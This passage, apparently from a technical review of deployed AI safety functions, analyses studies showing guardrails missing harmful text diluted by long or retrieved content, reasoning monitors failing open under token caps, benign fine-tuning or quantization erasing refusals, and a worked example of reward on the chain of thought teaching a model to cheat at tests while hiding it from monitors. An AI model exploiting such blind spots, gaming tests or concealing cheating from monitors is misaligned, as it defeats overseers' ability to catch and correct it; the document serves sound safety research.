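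Their finding about confidence does not depend on the size of an angle. While accuracy fell to 51.7%, the classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Noise can push a score far onto the wrong side of the boundary, where the formula that converts scores to probabilities returns a value near 0 or 1. High average confidence is therefore poor evidence that a probe still works. They also claim that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless text harder to separate, but they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruct model of 4 billion, so the difference could equally come from size.

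It is unclear whether random noise resembles a real update. Gaussian drift disturbs each comment independently, whereas an update applies one new function to all comments, so similar texts tend to move together and keep their order. Sahoo and colleagues offer Gaussian drift as a model of training noise or quantization errors, but Duan measured quantized models directly and found median AUROC losses of only 0.002 to 0.006. Sahoo and colleagues warn that their formulation may not reflect real updates, and the first unknown they list is the size of the drift in production updates. Their simulation shows how a linear classifier breaks when independent noise is strong enough, but it does not estimate how often an update is that strong.

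Measurements on real successors also show that a small rotation need not break a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on a second test set. This angle is between two directions averaged over many prompts, whereas the simulation measures the turn of a single state. The angle between the averaged directions is the one that matters for a probe, and it is many times larger than 1°.

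The bell-curve detector helps explain why such a large turn changes the ranking so little. If the harmful prompts' direction turns by 35° and nothing else changes, the gap between the curves shrinks from 3 to 3 × cos 35°, or about 2.46, and the AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.959. But at the fixed threshold of 2.326, the true-positive rate falls from 75% to 55%. Tsatsos judged the probes by AUROC and found them reusable. According to Shire and Kim, the same experiments also showed that the transferred probes, at their default threshold, flagged more harmless but alarming prompts on the reasoning models than before.

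## Retrieved documents, long conversations and new traffic as inputs to safety filters

Even if the backbone never changes, the text that a guardrail reads is an uncontrolled input. The chatbot company decides once whether the guardrail receives only the user's latest message, the whole conversation, or the complete prompt, including retrieved web pages. After that, the content varies with every request, and nobody tests or announces the changes.

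Many guardrails are themselves language models. The application fills in a template with a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge only the last message. The network then computes a score, called a logit, for each word that could come next. In the simplest design, the verdict depends on

margin = logit of "unsafe" − logit of "safe"

and the guardrail flags the message if the margin is above zero. The instruction to judge only the last message is just another part of the text. No separate mechanism shields the verdict from the surrounding words, so any of them can change the margin. If a harmful request has a margin only slightly above zero, an encyclopedia paragraph next to it may be enough to turn the verdict to "safe".

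### Adding Wikipedia passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how such passages affect guardrails' judgments. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven published test sets and used a keyword search to find the five best-matching passages for each in English Wikipedia. They had five guardrails classify each query twice, once on its own and once with its passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers. The other two were OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-oss models, which the researchers used as guardrails by giving them a classification prompt.

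The test of output screening was similar. Eight language models wrote 54,179 answers to the queries with passages, and each guardrail judged the same answer with and without the passages in the user's message.

A flip is a pair of verdicts that differ, and the flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of items. Calculating the flip rate requires no labels because it compares the guardrail with itself. A negative flip is one in which a correct verdict becomes incorrect, so counting negative flips requires labels.

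| | Queries (input) | Answers (output) |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range between guardrails | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Negative share of flips | 72% | 64% |
| Source of the correct labels | All queries harmful by design | 150 flips labelled by hand |

Llama Guard 4 did worst on queries. It flipped on 24% of them, and about 90% of those flips were negative. It newly missed about 21.6% of the harmful queries and newly caught about 2.4%, so its true-positive rate fell by 19 points. Averaged over the five guardrails, the share of missed queries rose by 7.3 points. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guardrail for queries but the least stable for answers, where it flipped in 15% of cases.

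The evidence on answers is weaker. The researchers labelled only 30 flips per guardrail, and the negative share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. A negative flip on an answer can also mean that the guardrail has started blocking something harmless. In a sample of 200 flips that included answers to harmless questions, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

The direction of the change is clearer for queries. She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries of a kind that guardrails often flag wrongly. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so the passages made the guardrails more accurate on harmless queries. Encyclopedic text probably pushes verdicts towards "safe" whatever the query is. The researchers suggest that guardrails may treat informative prose as a sign of safety, or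 may default to "safe" when a complicated input makes the classification uncertain, but they tested neither idea. The shift is harder for the chatbot company to notice because fewer false alarms also mean fewer complaints from users. The number of flags would fall too, but a company that has just launched document search has no earlier figures for the same kind of traffic to compare it with.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B flipped on 12.4% of answers with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other guardrails' flip rates on answers rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points as passages were added. She et al. conclude that length is probably not the main cause. However, the flip rate doesn't show the direction of the flips, and adding text weakened two guardrails more than their flip rates suggest. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful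 queries were negative, so gains and losses almost cancelled out. With ten passages, 95% were negative. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%.

Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, more than relevant ones did for some guardrails and fewer for others. A second search method, which matches passages by meaning, lowered the flip rates on queries but did not change the pattern. All the passages came from Wikipedia, so a company whose chatbot retrieves customer emails or forum posts would need to measure the flip rates itself.

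The researchers tried two general remedies, and neither helped much:

- More reasoning before the verdict reduced GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on answers. GPT-oss-20B used up its allowance of text while reasoning and gave no verdict in around 20% of cases.
- A prompt telling the guardrail to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five guardrails on queries and for all five on answers. On queries, however, it increased the negative share for four of the five.

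The company can avoid this problem by sending the guardrail only the user's message, as in the experiment's baseline, and screening the documents separately. This is less useful when a request only makes sense together with a document, such as "explain the third step in more detail".

### Dilution by harmless text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found a much larger effect with longer inputs. The study placed harmful and harmless items inside Wikipedia text that several guardrails had rated as safe, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. It tested 13 guardrail models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. As length increased, the guardrails caught a smaller share of the harmful items, with an average drop of 50 percentage points, while the average share of harmless items they passed hardly changed. Llama Guard 4 caught 55.5% of the harmful items at 256 words,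 25.1% at 1,024 words and 7.3% at 32,768 words.

Other kinds of filler gave similar results. The table shows the average true-positive rate of six guardrails.

| Harmless text around the harmful item | 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Program code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

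Long inputs make harmful content harder to detect mainly because harmless text dilutes it, although length itself also has an effect. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole input by repeating a harmful item, the true-positive rate fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% when harmless text filled the space.

The guardrail's attention weights fit this explanation. These weights set how much each part of the text contributes to a language model's computation at a given position, and they add up to 1. Chen and colleagues examined them at the position where the guardrail produces its verdict. As the harmless text grew, the weight on the harmful item fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value, the margin between "unsafe" and "safe" shrank, and more verdicts changed to "safe". Hiding everything except the harmful item raised the true-positive rate from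 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24.0%, so the improvement did not come from shortening the input.

Dilution may also explain why a single passage had such a large effect in the Wikipedia experiment. A dozen-word query makes up less than a tenth of the text once a 1,000-character passage is added, and further passages can only reduce that small share. The two studies also agree on which guardrails are affected least. A safety version of GPT-oss-20B lost 15 points in the LongGuard test, the smallest loss of all.

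A simple remedy is to split the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, screen each one, and flag the input if any piece is flagged. On the researchers' own benchmark, this raised the average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, from 64.9 to 82.0 when the piece size was adjusted to the input's length. Harmful items are common in that benchmark, but only one in a thousand in the chatbot's traffic. An input of 32,768 words contains 64 pieces of 512 words, and if each piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 47% of harmless inputs of that length would trigger at least one. The company therefore has to set a new threshold using its own long inputs. Chen and colleagues built their inputs artificially, so their figures show how sensitive guardrails are to dilution, not how many harmful messages escape detection in real use.

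### Safeguards in long conversations

Conversations can grow long without any change to the application. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly refer a user to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI separately reported that its filters had sometimes let content through because a classifier underestimated the content's severity. The statement includes no failure rates, but it is unusually direct evidence because OpenAI can see real conversations that outside researchers cannot.

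OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI also put the new model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%. OpenAI later added summaries of safety-relevant context and reported that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These results, which OpenAI measured on its own product, suggest that developers can reduce the problem, but they give no assurance to a business that runs a different model.

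Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured refusals at much greater lengths. They gave agents (language models that can operate software tools) harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of padding. When the padding was random tokens placed after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

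At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate hardly made it more dangerous, because it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its additional refusals. Random tokens are also a poor imitation of a conversation. Still, the experiment shows that a refusal rate measured on short prompts can't predict the rate on long ones, or even whether it will rise or fall.

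Tests that stop after the first reply will miss such failures. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a collection of real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. The researchers selected conversations that went wrong, so the collection can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can fail within a few ordinary turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that first refused became much more likely to comply when hostile users persisted.

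A guardrail that screens each message alone misses risks that only become visible over several messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested this on 240 artificial sessions of eight user messages each. Scoring each session by its highest-scoring message gave an AUROC of 0.55, which was not distinguishable from chance. GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole transcript, achieved 1.00. This perfect result suggests that the sessions were easy to tell apart once the whole text was visible, so the same judge would probably do worse on real ones. But when a guardrail reads the whole transcript, every harmless message dilutes the harmful ones, and the LongGuard results with real chats as filler apply. The guardrail could instead screen both the latest message and a short window of recent ones, though it could still miss a risk that builds up over hundreds of messages.

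### Traffic that changes over time

Even if every message stays short, the guardrail may receive messages unlike those in its tests. Users adopt new words, current events introduce new topics, and the company may launch its service in another country.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 fixed models, including two commercial moderation services, identified hateful posts in a set of English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models' F1 scores for hateful posts fell over the period. GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.60, which looks like a serious loss of protection.

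Most of that fall has another cause. The score is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of hateful posts caught, FP the number of harmless posts flagged and FN the number of hateful posts missed. If hateful posts become rarer, TP falls while FP does not, so F1 drops even if the filter is exactly as good as before. Working backwards from the published scores, about half of the 2017 posts were hateful but only about 30% of the 2022 posts. GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful ones in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from 30% to about 36%. With no change in either rate, the new mix alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.64.

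Some models do seem to have lost detections. The true-positive rate of FLAN-T5-large, an older open model, fell from 78% to about 70%, but the 2017 sample contains only about 60 hateful posts, so chance could explain the difference. The commercial Moderation API caught only about 2 of those 60 posts and did equally badly on the 2022 posts, perhaps partly because it uses a different definition of hate. A company whose users wrote like this would have had almost no protection from the first day, and tracking the filter's performance over the years would have shown no decline.

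New vocabulary has a more direct effect. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined synonym. For six of the 20 models, the verdict changed on more than 10% of the sentences, and for GPT-4o it changed on 9.4%. These figures count changes in either direction, so they measure instability, not how much protection was lost.

Other work reports clearer losses for classifiers trained on text from one period. According to *HALTT* (2026), a study of hateful vocabulary over more than a century, earlier experiments consistently found that performance dropped sharply on text written long before or after the training data. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested two toxicity filters without updating them. The first, trained on older comments from news sites, caught 84.5% of the toxic comments in a later sample from the same source. The second,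 trained on a dataset called Jigsaw, caught 71.1% in a different dataset that people had written to be difficult for classifiers. Retraining part of each filter on selected new examples raised the first figure by about 3 points, to 87.8%, and the second by about 14, to 85.2%. The filters had different training data, so the comparison is rough, but a new group of users may weaken a filter more than another year with the same users. *DriftGuard* also found that a general statistical alarm for changed text can miss the changes that matter for safety.

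A change of language can weaken a safety filter just as much. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), GPT-4o-mini caught 83.7% of 49 harmful prompts in English and 63.3% of them in Spanish. The prompts contained a string of meaningless characters, but these hardly affected the scores in either language. With so few prompts, the size of the gap is uncertain. Smaller tests in other languages mostly showed losses of 15 to 25 points.

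### Reasoning monitors that return no verdict

A guardrail can also fail to return a usable verdict, rather than returning a wrong one. In the LongGuard experiment, WildGuard gave an unreadable reply to 39.7% of the longest inputs, and one of Nvidia's Nemotron guardrails did so for 36.0%. The effect depends on how the application handles a missing verdict.

Leong studied this problem in reasoning models that act as safety monitors. These models write hidden reasoning before a visible answer, and both count towards the application's token limit. A developer who expects only a number between 0 and 1 may set a low limit to save money. The model can then use every token on reasoning and return an empty reply with no error code.

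With a cap of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned 0 valid scores for 100 prompts, half of them harmful. With 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. For o3, Leong also measured caps in between and fitted the share of valid replies with the curve

share valid = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*T* − *T*₅₀)))

where *T* is the cap, *T*₅₀ is the cap at which half the replies are valid, and *k* determines how steeply the curve rises.

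| Prompts | *T*₅₀ | *k* | Cap for 90% valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 46 tokens | 0.173 | 59 tokens |
| Harmful | 117 tokens | 0.047 | 164 tokens |

The gap between the two rows is dangerous because it is easy to miss. At a cap of 80 tokens, the curves predict valid scores for 99.7% of harmless prompts but only about 15% of harmful ones, for which Leong measured 13%. A developer who tests the monitor with everyday questions would see it work almost every time. Routine figures would not reveal the problem either. About 850 of the chatbot's 1,000 harmful prompts a day would get no score, but among a million prompts that lowers the share of valid replies by less than 0.1 percentage points.

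If the application treats an empty reply as safe, the monitor fails open and passes most of the prompts it is meant to catch. Treating an empty reply as dangerous makes the monitor fail closed. Leong's program replaced empty replies with 1.0, the highest risk score, so 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. Leong initially attributed this to the models' safety training.

The complete failure at 16 tokens is convincing because it occurred in all three models and has a simple explanation. The difference between harmless and harmful prompts is less certain. Leong measured it only on o3, and the harmful prompts were also longer and contained the meaningless characters, so the extra reasoning may not have been due to harmfulness. Nobody has replicated the experiment, and Leong has withdrawn an earlier figure of 154 tokens for the harmful prompts, which the paper now gives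 as 117.

Leong recommends treating every empty reply as a monitor failure. Raising the token cap is not always enough. In a small test with a cap of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini rated harmless prompts correctly but returned no valid score for any of ten harmful ones.

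## Fine-tuning and compression that weaken a model's trained refusals

If a harmful request gets past the guardrail and the probe, the backbone may still refuse it. The same weights produce its refusals and its other abilities, so an update made for another purpose can weaken the refusals. For example, the chatbot company might train the model further on its own support tickets, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The company would then check that the answers were still good, but might not think to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

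Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA trains only a small adapter. Like quantization, pruning compresses a model. It sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons, in the hope that the model can work without them. Engineers quantize and prune to save money, not to change what the model does, so it is tempting to skip the safety tests.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Fine-tuning on harmless data such as the Alpaca instructions can degrade a model's safety training, according to Shire and Kim's summary of *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

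Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the effect on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each on 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples with no harmful requests or refusals. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model a published set of harmful requests and had GPT-4o mini judge which answers were unsafe. They also ran three ordinary capability tests: MMLU (exam questions with four options), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and ARC-Easy (school science). All figures are averages over two training runs.

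| Model and update | Unsafe answers | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full, 100 examples | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% | 83.7% → 75.3% | 82.2% → 70.4% |
| Llama, full, 5,000 examples | 6.2% → 71.2% | 68.6% → 28.0% | 83.7% → 72.6% | 82.2% → 55.4% |
| Llama, LoRA, 100 examples | 6.2% → 2.4% | 68.6% → 68.2% | 83.7% → 85.8% | 82.2% → 83.7% |
| Llama, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 6.2% → 44.8% | 68.6% → 65.3% | 83.7% → 86.2% | 82.2% → 76.1% |
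| Qwen, full, 100 examples | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% | 85.9% → 85.2% | 81.7% → 74.5% |
| Qwen, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 7.3% → 9.1% | 74.3% → 71.7% | 85.9% → 86.6% | 81.7% → 79.3% |
| Llama with extra safety training, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 0% → 31.2% | 63.1% → 63.2% | 84.7% → 85.2% | 72.5% → 74.4% |

Guo and colleagues understate how much ordinary ability Llama lost under full fine-tuning when they describe such losses as mild compared with the loss of refusals. Training on 100 examples five times each, which took only 25 steps at their batch size, lowered its MMLU score by 14 points. After training on 5,000 examples, the model scored 28%, when guessing would give 25%. Any company that ran a capability test would have rejected this model. Their training settings were probably harsh, and they cite earlier work that blames such losses partly on aggressive settings.

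The last row is more worrying because unsafe answers rose from none to nearly a third while all three capability scores went up slightly, so capability tests would not have revealed the problem. A few thousand examples and an adapter are also closer to what a company would use. The same kind of update did little harm to Qwen, so the result for one model is a poor guide to another.

Training on data much narrower than Alpaca can also weaken refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially weakened refusals in a Gemma and a Llama model, though less than training on harmful data did.

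### Compressed models that write well

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good text quality can replace a safety test. It covers 51 versions of six models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. Most versions use GGUF, a family of formats for running models on local machines, at several levels of precision. Eleven use AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that store the weights in 4 bits. Kadadekar called a version a hidden danger if its text quality stayed within 2 points of the original's while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, and a tenth narrowly missed the quality threshold. The table lists six of the nine and measures quality by BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with a reference text's.

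| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 points | −61.8 points |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 points | −15.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 points | −12.3 points |

A team that looked only at quality would have approved all of these models and might have considered Llama-3.2-1B improved. The number of bits does not predict the damage either. Refusals, as counted by a judge model, changed by up to 57 points under AWQ but by no more than 2.7 points under Q4_K_M, a GGUF format that also uses about 4 bits.

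The smaller losses depend on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them both by matching typical phrases and with a judge model, and for one version the two counts differed by 65 points. In another GGUF format, Q3_K_S, the judge's count changed by at most 8.2 points, yet the list of hidden dangers includes a Q3_K_S version with a loss of 13.6 points. The collapse under AWQ and GPTQ is better supported, since the judge's count also changed by more than 50 points in each group. The largest losses occurred in models with one to three billion parameters, and Kadadekar warns against extending the results to much larger models.

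Compression can affect a model's refusals even when its weights don't change. While a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache, and quantizing this cache saves memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compares several models' refusals on 320 harmful prompts with and without this quantization. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B refused 38.4% of the prompts, slightly more than the 37.5% it refused without quantization. But it answered about 19 of the 120 prompts it had previously refused, which the total didn't show because it also refused about 22 prompts it had previously answered. With a 3-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B's overall refusal rate fell from 51.9% to 32.8%.

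Any small disturbance might cause some of these reversals, since a model may either refuse or answer a borderline prompt. The KV-cache figures alone aren't enough to tell. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) examines this by comparing quantization with other disturbances of matched size.

Compressing the input can also weaken refusals. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* tested encoders that turn a long text into a compact internal form. Models from several families refused less often when given this form, even though it preserved the text's meaning.

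The evidence on pruning is less direct because *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) isn't specifically about refusals. It shows that pruning can silence a component or reverse its effect, and that a standard check can miss the damage. A model with a reversed component may score better on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, than a model with a silenced one. The harm might then appear only with unusual inputs or after further fine-tuning.

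### Why refusals are so easily lost

One explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reviews work that traces them to a few per cent of the neurons, or to a single direction in the model's internal states. An update that happens to disturb that part can badly weaken refusals without affecting much else.

Guo and colleagues looked for this concentration with the Fisher matrix. For each of *N* harmful prompts they computed the gradient *g*, a list of how strongly the log-probability of a refusal responds to each weight. If an update changes the weights by a small amount δ, then approximately

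average squared change in log-probability = δᵀ*F*δ, with *F* = (1/*N*) Σ *gg*ᵀ

The eigenvalues of *F* measure how sensitive refusals are to change in separate directions. In the starting model, the largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples increased the largest eigenvalue in part of the last layer 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a narrow path near the model's output.

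I would be an overstatement to treat these figures as proof.

Refusals are worded almost identically, unlike answers to science questions, so the gradients for refusals would tend to point in similar directions even if the network stored both abilities in the same way. The gradient also grows whenever the model assigns a lower probability to the refusal, so the 11-fold rise may be a result of the loss of refusals rather than its cause.

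Kadadekar's measurements only partly fit the single-direction account. The refusal direction in the AWQ and GPTQ versions stayed almost parallel to the original, with a cosine above 0.97, even where refusals had collapsed. The context-compression study found that internal states had become weaker along the refusal direction, which a cosine between directions would not show because it measures only the angle.

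Another explanation concerns the first words of the answer. Every example in a dataset like Alpaca begins by doing what the user asked, so the model may learn to begin that way whatever the request. Guo and colleagues tracked the difference

margin = highest logit of a refusal word − highest logit of a compliance word

through the layers, at the position where the answer starts. In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal words still gained support in the later layers, but the compliance words gained more. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one safety-trained Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The phrase adds no knowledge about what is harmful, so the models had apparently kept that knowledge.

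They also copied the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original margin. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any computation follows the last layer, and replacing its state therefore replaces nearly everything that determines the first word.

Simple forgetting explains less of the loss. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after a 100-example fine-tune, which would be surprising if the model had lost the underlying knowledge. Guo and colleagues do find forgetting after 5,000 examples, when MMLU scores fall sharply. But the safety-trained Llama with an adapter lost refusals without losing any MMLU points, so general forgetting can't fully explain the loss there either.

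Earlier researchers had blamed the weakened refusals on particular harmless examples whose gradients conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 examples with the least conflict. It still gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Another selection method gave 66.7%. Selecting data carefully may reduce the harm to a model's refusals, but a company can't rely on it to prevent that harm.

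The first-words account has the best support of these, at least for small fine-tunes of small models. It is compatible with concentration, because a narrow path near the output could select the first words.

### Protecting and restoring refusals

Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning is the easiest protection to adopt, and in these experiments it also preserved ordinary abilities better. Its benefit shrinks as the training data grow; Llama's unsafe answers rose from 2.4% to 44.8%. Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect, but it helped less. After 5,000 examples, Qwen gave 60.3% unsafe answers with ASAM and 57.9% without it.

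Extra safety training before an update can lower a model's capability without making its refusals last. Training Llama on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals reduced its unsafe answers to zero, but lowered its score by 5.6 points on MMLU and 9.7 on ARC-Easy. Training on only 256 examples also reduced unsafe answers to zero, with a much smaller loss in capability. After a LoRA update on 100 harmless examples, however, the model trained on 256 examples gave 24.5% unsafe answers, ten times as many as the Llama model without the extra training, so a perfect refusal score before an update does not indicate that the refusals will survive it.

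Repairing a model's refusals after fine-tuning seems to require little data. Ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero after a 100-example fine-tune, and fifty were enough after a 5,000-example one. Most capability scores stayed level or improved, although one model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests do not measure whether the repaired model has also started to refuse harmless requests. The repair may also affect the probe, since short safety fine-tunes shifted its false-positive rates in Shire and Kim's work much more than general fine-tunes did.

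Other methods try to protect refusals during the update itself. *RefusalGuard* constrains fine-tuning to preserve the internal structure behind refusals. After fine-tuning on the maths data, refusals stayed largely intact and maths scores were competitive. *Addition by Subtraction* retrains a model so that refusals depend on a larger share of its neurons. For compressed models, *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a safety patch applied after quantization, and the context-compression study restored refusals to near their original rate with a run-time adjustment that needs no retraining.

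Kadadekar didn't test such patches and recommends measuring safety directly, at the same time as quality. Less aggressive formats also help. In the GGUF formats with 5 or more bits, the judge's count of refusals never changed by more than 2.7 points, though the model files are larger.

### A working probe on a model that no longer refuses

*Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, an anonymous 2026 submission cited by Shire and Kim, reports that an activation probe for harmful inputs can keep its AUROC on a compressed model, but that this does not show the model still refuses. A company that tests the probe after compressing its backbone may therefore mistake a stable AUROC for evidence that the model's safety training has survived. The submission is still under review, and Shire and Kim mention it only briefly and give no refusal rates.

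The finding is plausible because the two safety functions use different parts of the computation. A high AUROC means only that the probe can still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts at its layer, which is often in the middle of the network. To refuse, the model also needs its later layers to use that difference when producing a response. Guo and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning disrupts this later step without disrupting the recognition of harm. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also reports that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusals but preserved the detection of harm in models that take spoken input.

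Suppose the chatbot's probe catches 750 of the 1,000 harmful prompts a day and leaves 250 to the backbone's refusals. At Llama's original rate of 6.2%, about 16 of those 250 prompts would get an unsafe answer. After the LoRA update on 5,000 examples, the rate is 44.8% and the number would be 112, even if the probe still flagged the same 750 prompts. This assumes that the prompts the probe misses are no harder to refuse than the others. If they are harder, both numbers would be higher.

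Intact refusals are equally poor evidence about the probe, because the threshold can drift while the model's behaviour stays the same. Compression can also weaken both the refusals and the probe. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous submission found that the probe flagged fewer prompts at its fixed threshold under 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. The submission's remedy is to re-centre the probe's inputs on the compressed model's average internal state, which does not change the model's refusals.

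## Training errors that expose the chain of thought to the reward

If the chatbot's backbone is a reasoning model, the company can add a fourth safety function, a chain-of-thought monitor. This is usually another language model that reads the reasoning the backbone writes before answering or acting, and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat at a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting, a monitor with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than one that received only the actions and final answers.

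The monitor depends on the backbone's developer not rewarding or penalising the reasoning text itself during training. Such training could make the text look acceptable without changing what the model does. The chatbot company cannot check whether the developer met this condition, because the model was trained elsewhere before the company received it. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had broken this condition by mistake.

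### How a reward can change the reasoning but not the behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the result or another language model that reads a record of the attempt. If *x* is the task, *c* the chain of thought and *a* the model's answer or actions, then

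- intended reward = *r*(*x*, *a*)
- reward after the error = *r*(*x*, *c*, *a*)

Training adjusts the model's reasoning whether or not the reward depends on the chain of thought. But when the reward scores only actions, as intended, two attempts with the same actions get the same score however the model worded its reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to word it in a particular way.

Suppose honest attempts at a programming task pass its tests 40% of the time, and a certain form of cheating always passes. A grader mistakenly receives the chain of thought and deducts 0.3 points if the text mentions the cheating.

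| Attempt | Average reward as intended | Average reward after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Cheating, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A larger deduction does not solve the problem. With a deduction of 0.7 points, cheating openly earns less than honest work, but cheating that leaves no evidence in the text still earns the full reward, which is the highest available. However, training might make the model more honest if the model rarely cheats this way.

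The error itself can be as small as a missing line of code that should have removed the reasoning before the record went to the grader. The grader then receives a longer text and returns a valid score. Nothing crashes, and the average reward rises during training as it should. The monitor's flags may even suggest an improvement. Say the model cheats in 50 of 1,000 test episodes before training, and the monitor catches 40 of them:

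| State of the model | Episodes with cheating | Caught by the monitor | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| After training that reduced cheating | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| After training that changed only the reasoning | 50 | 8 | 16% |

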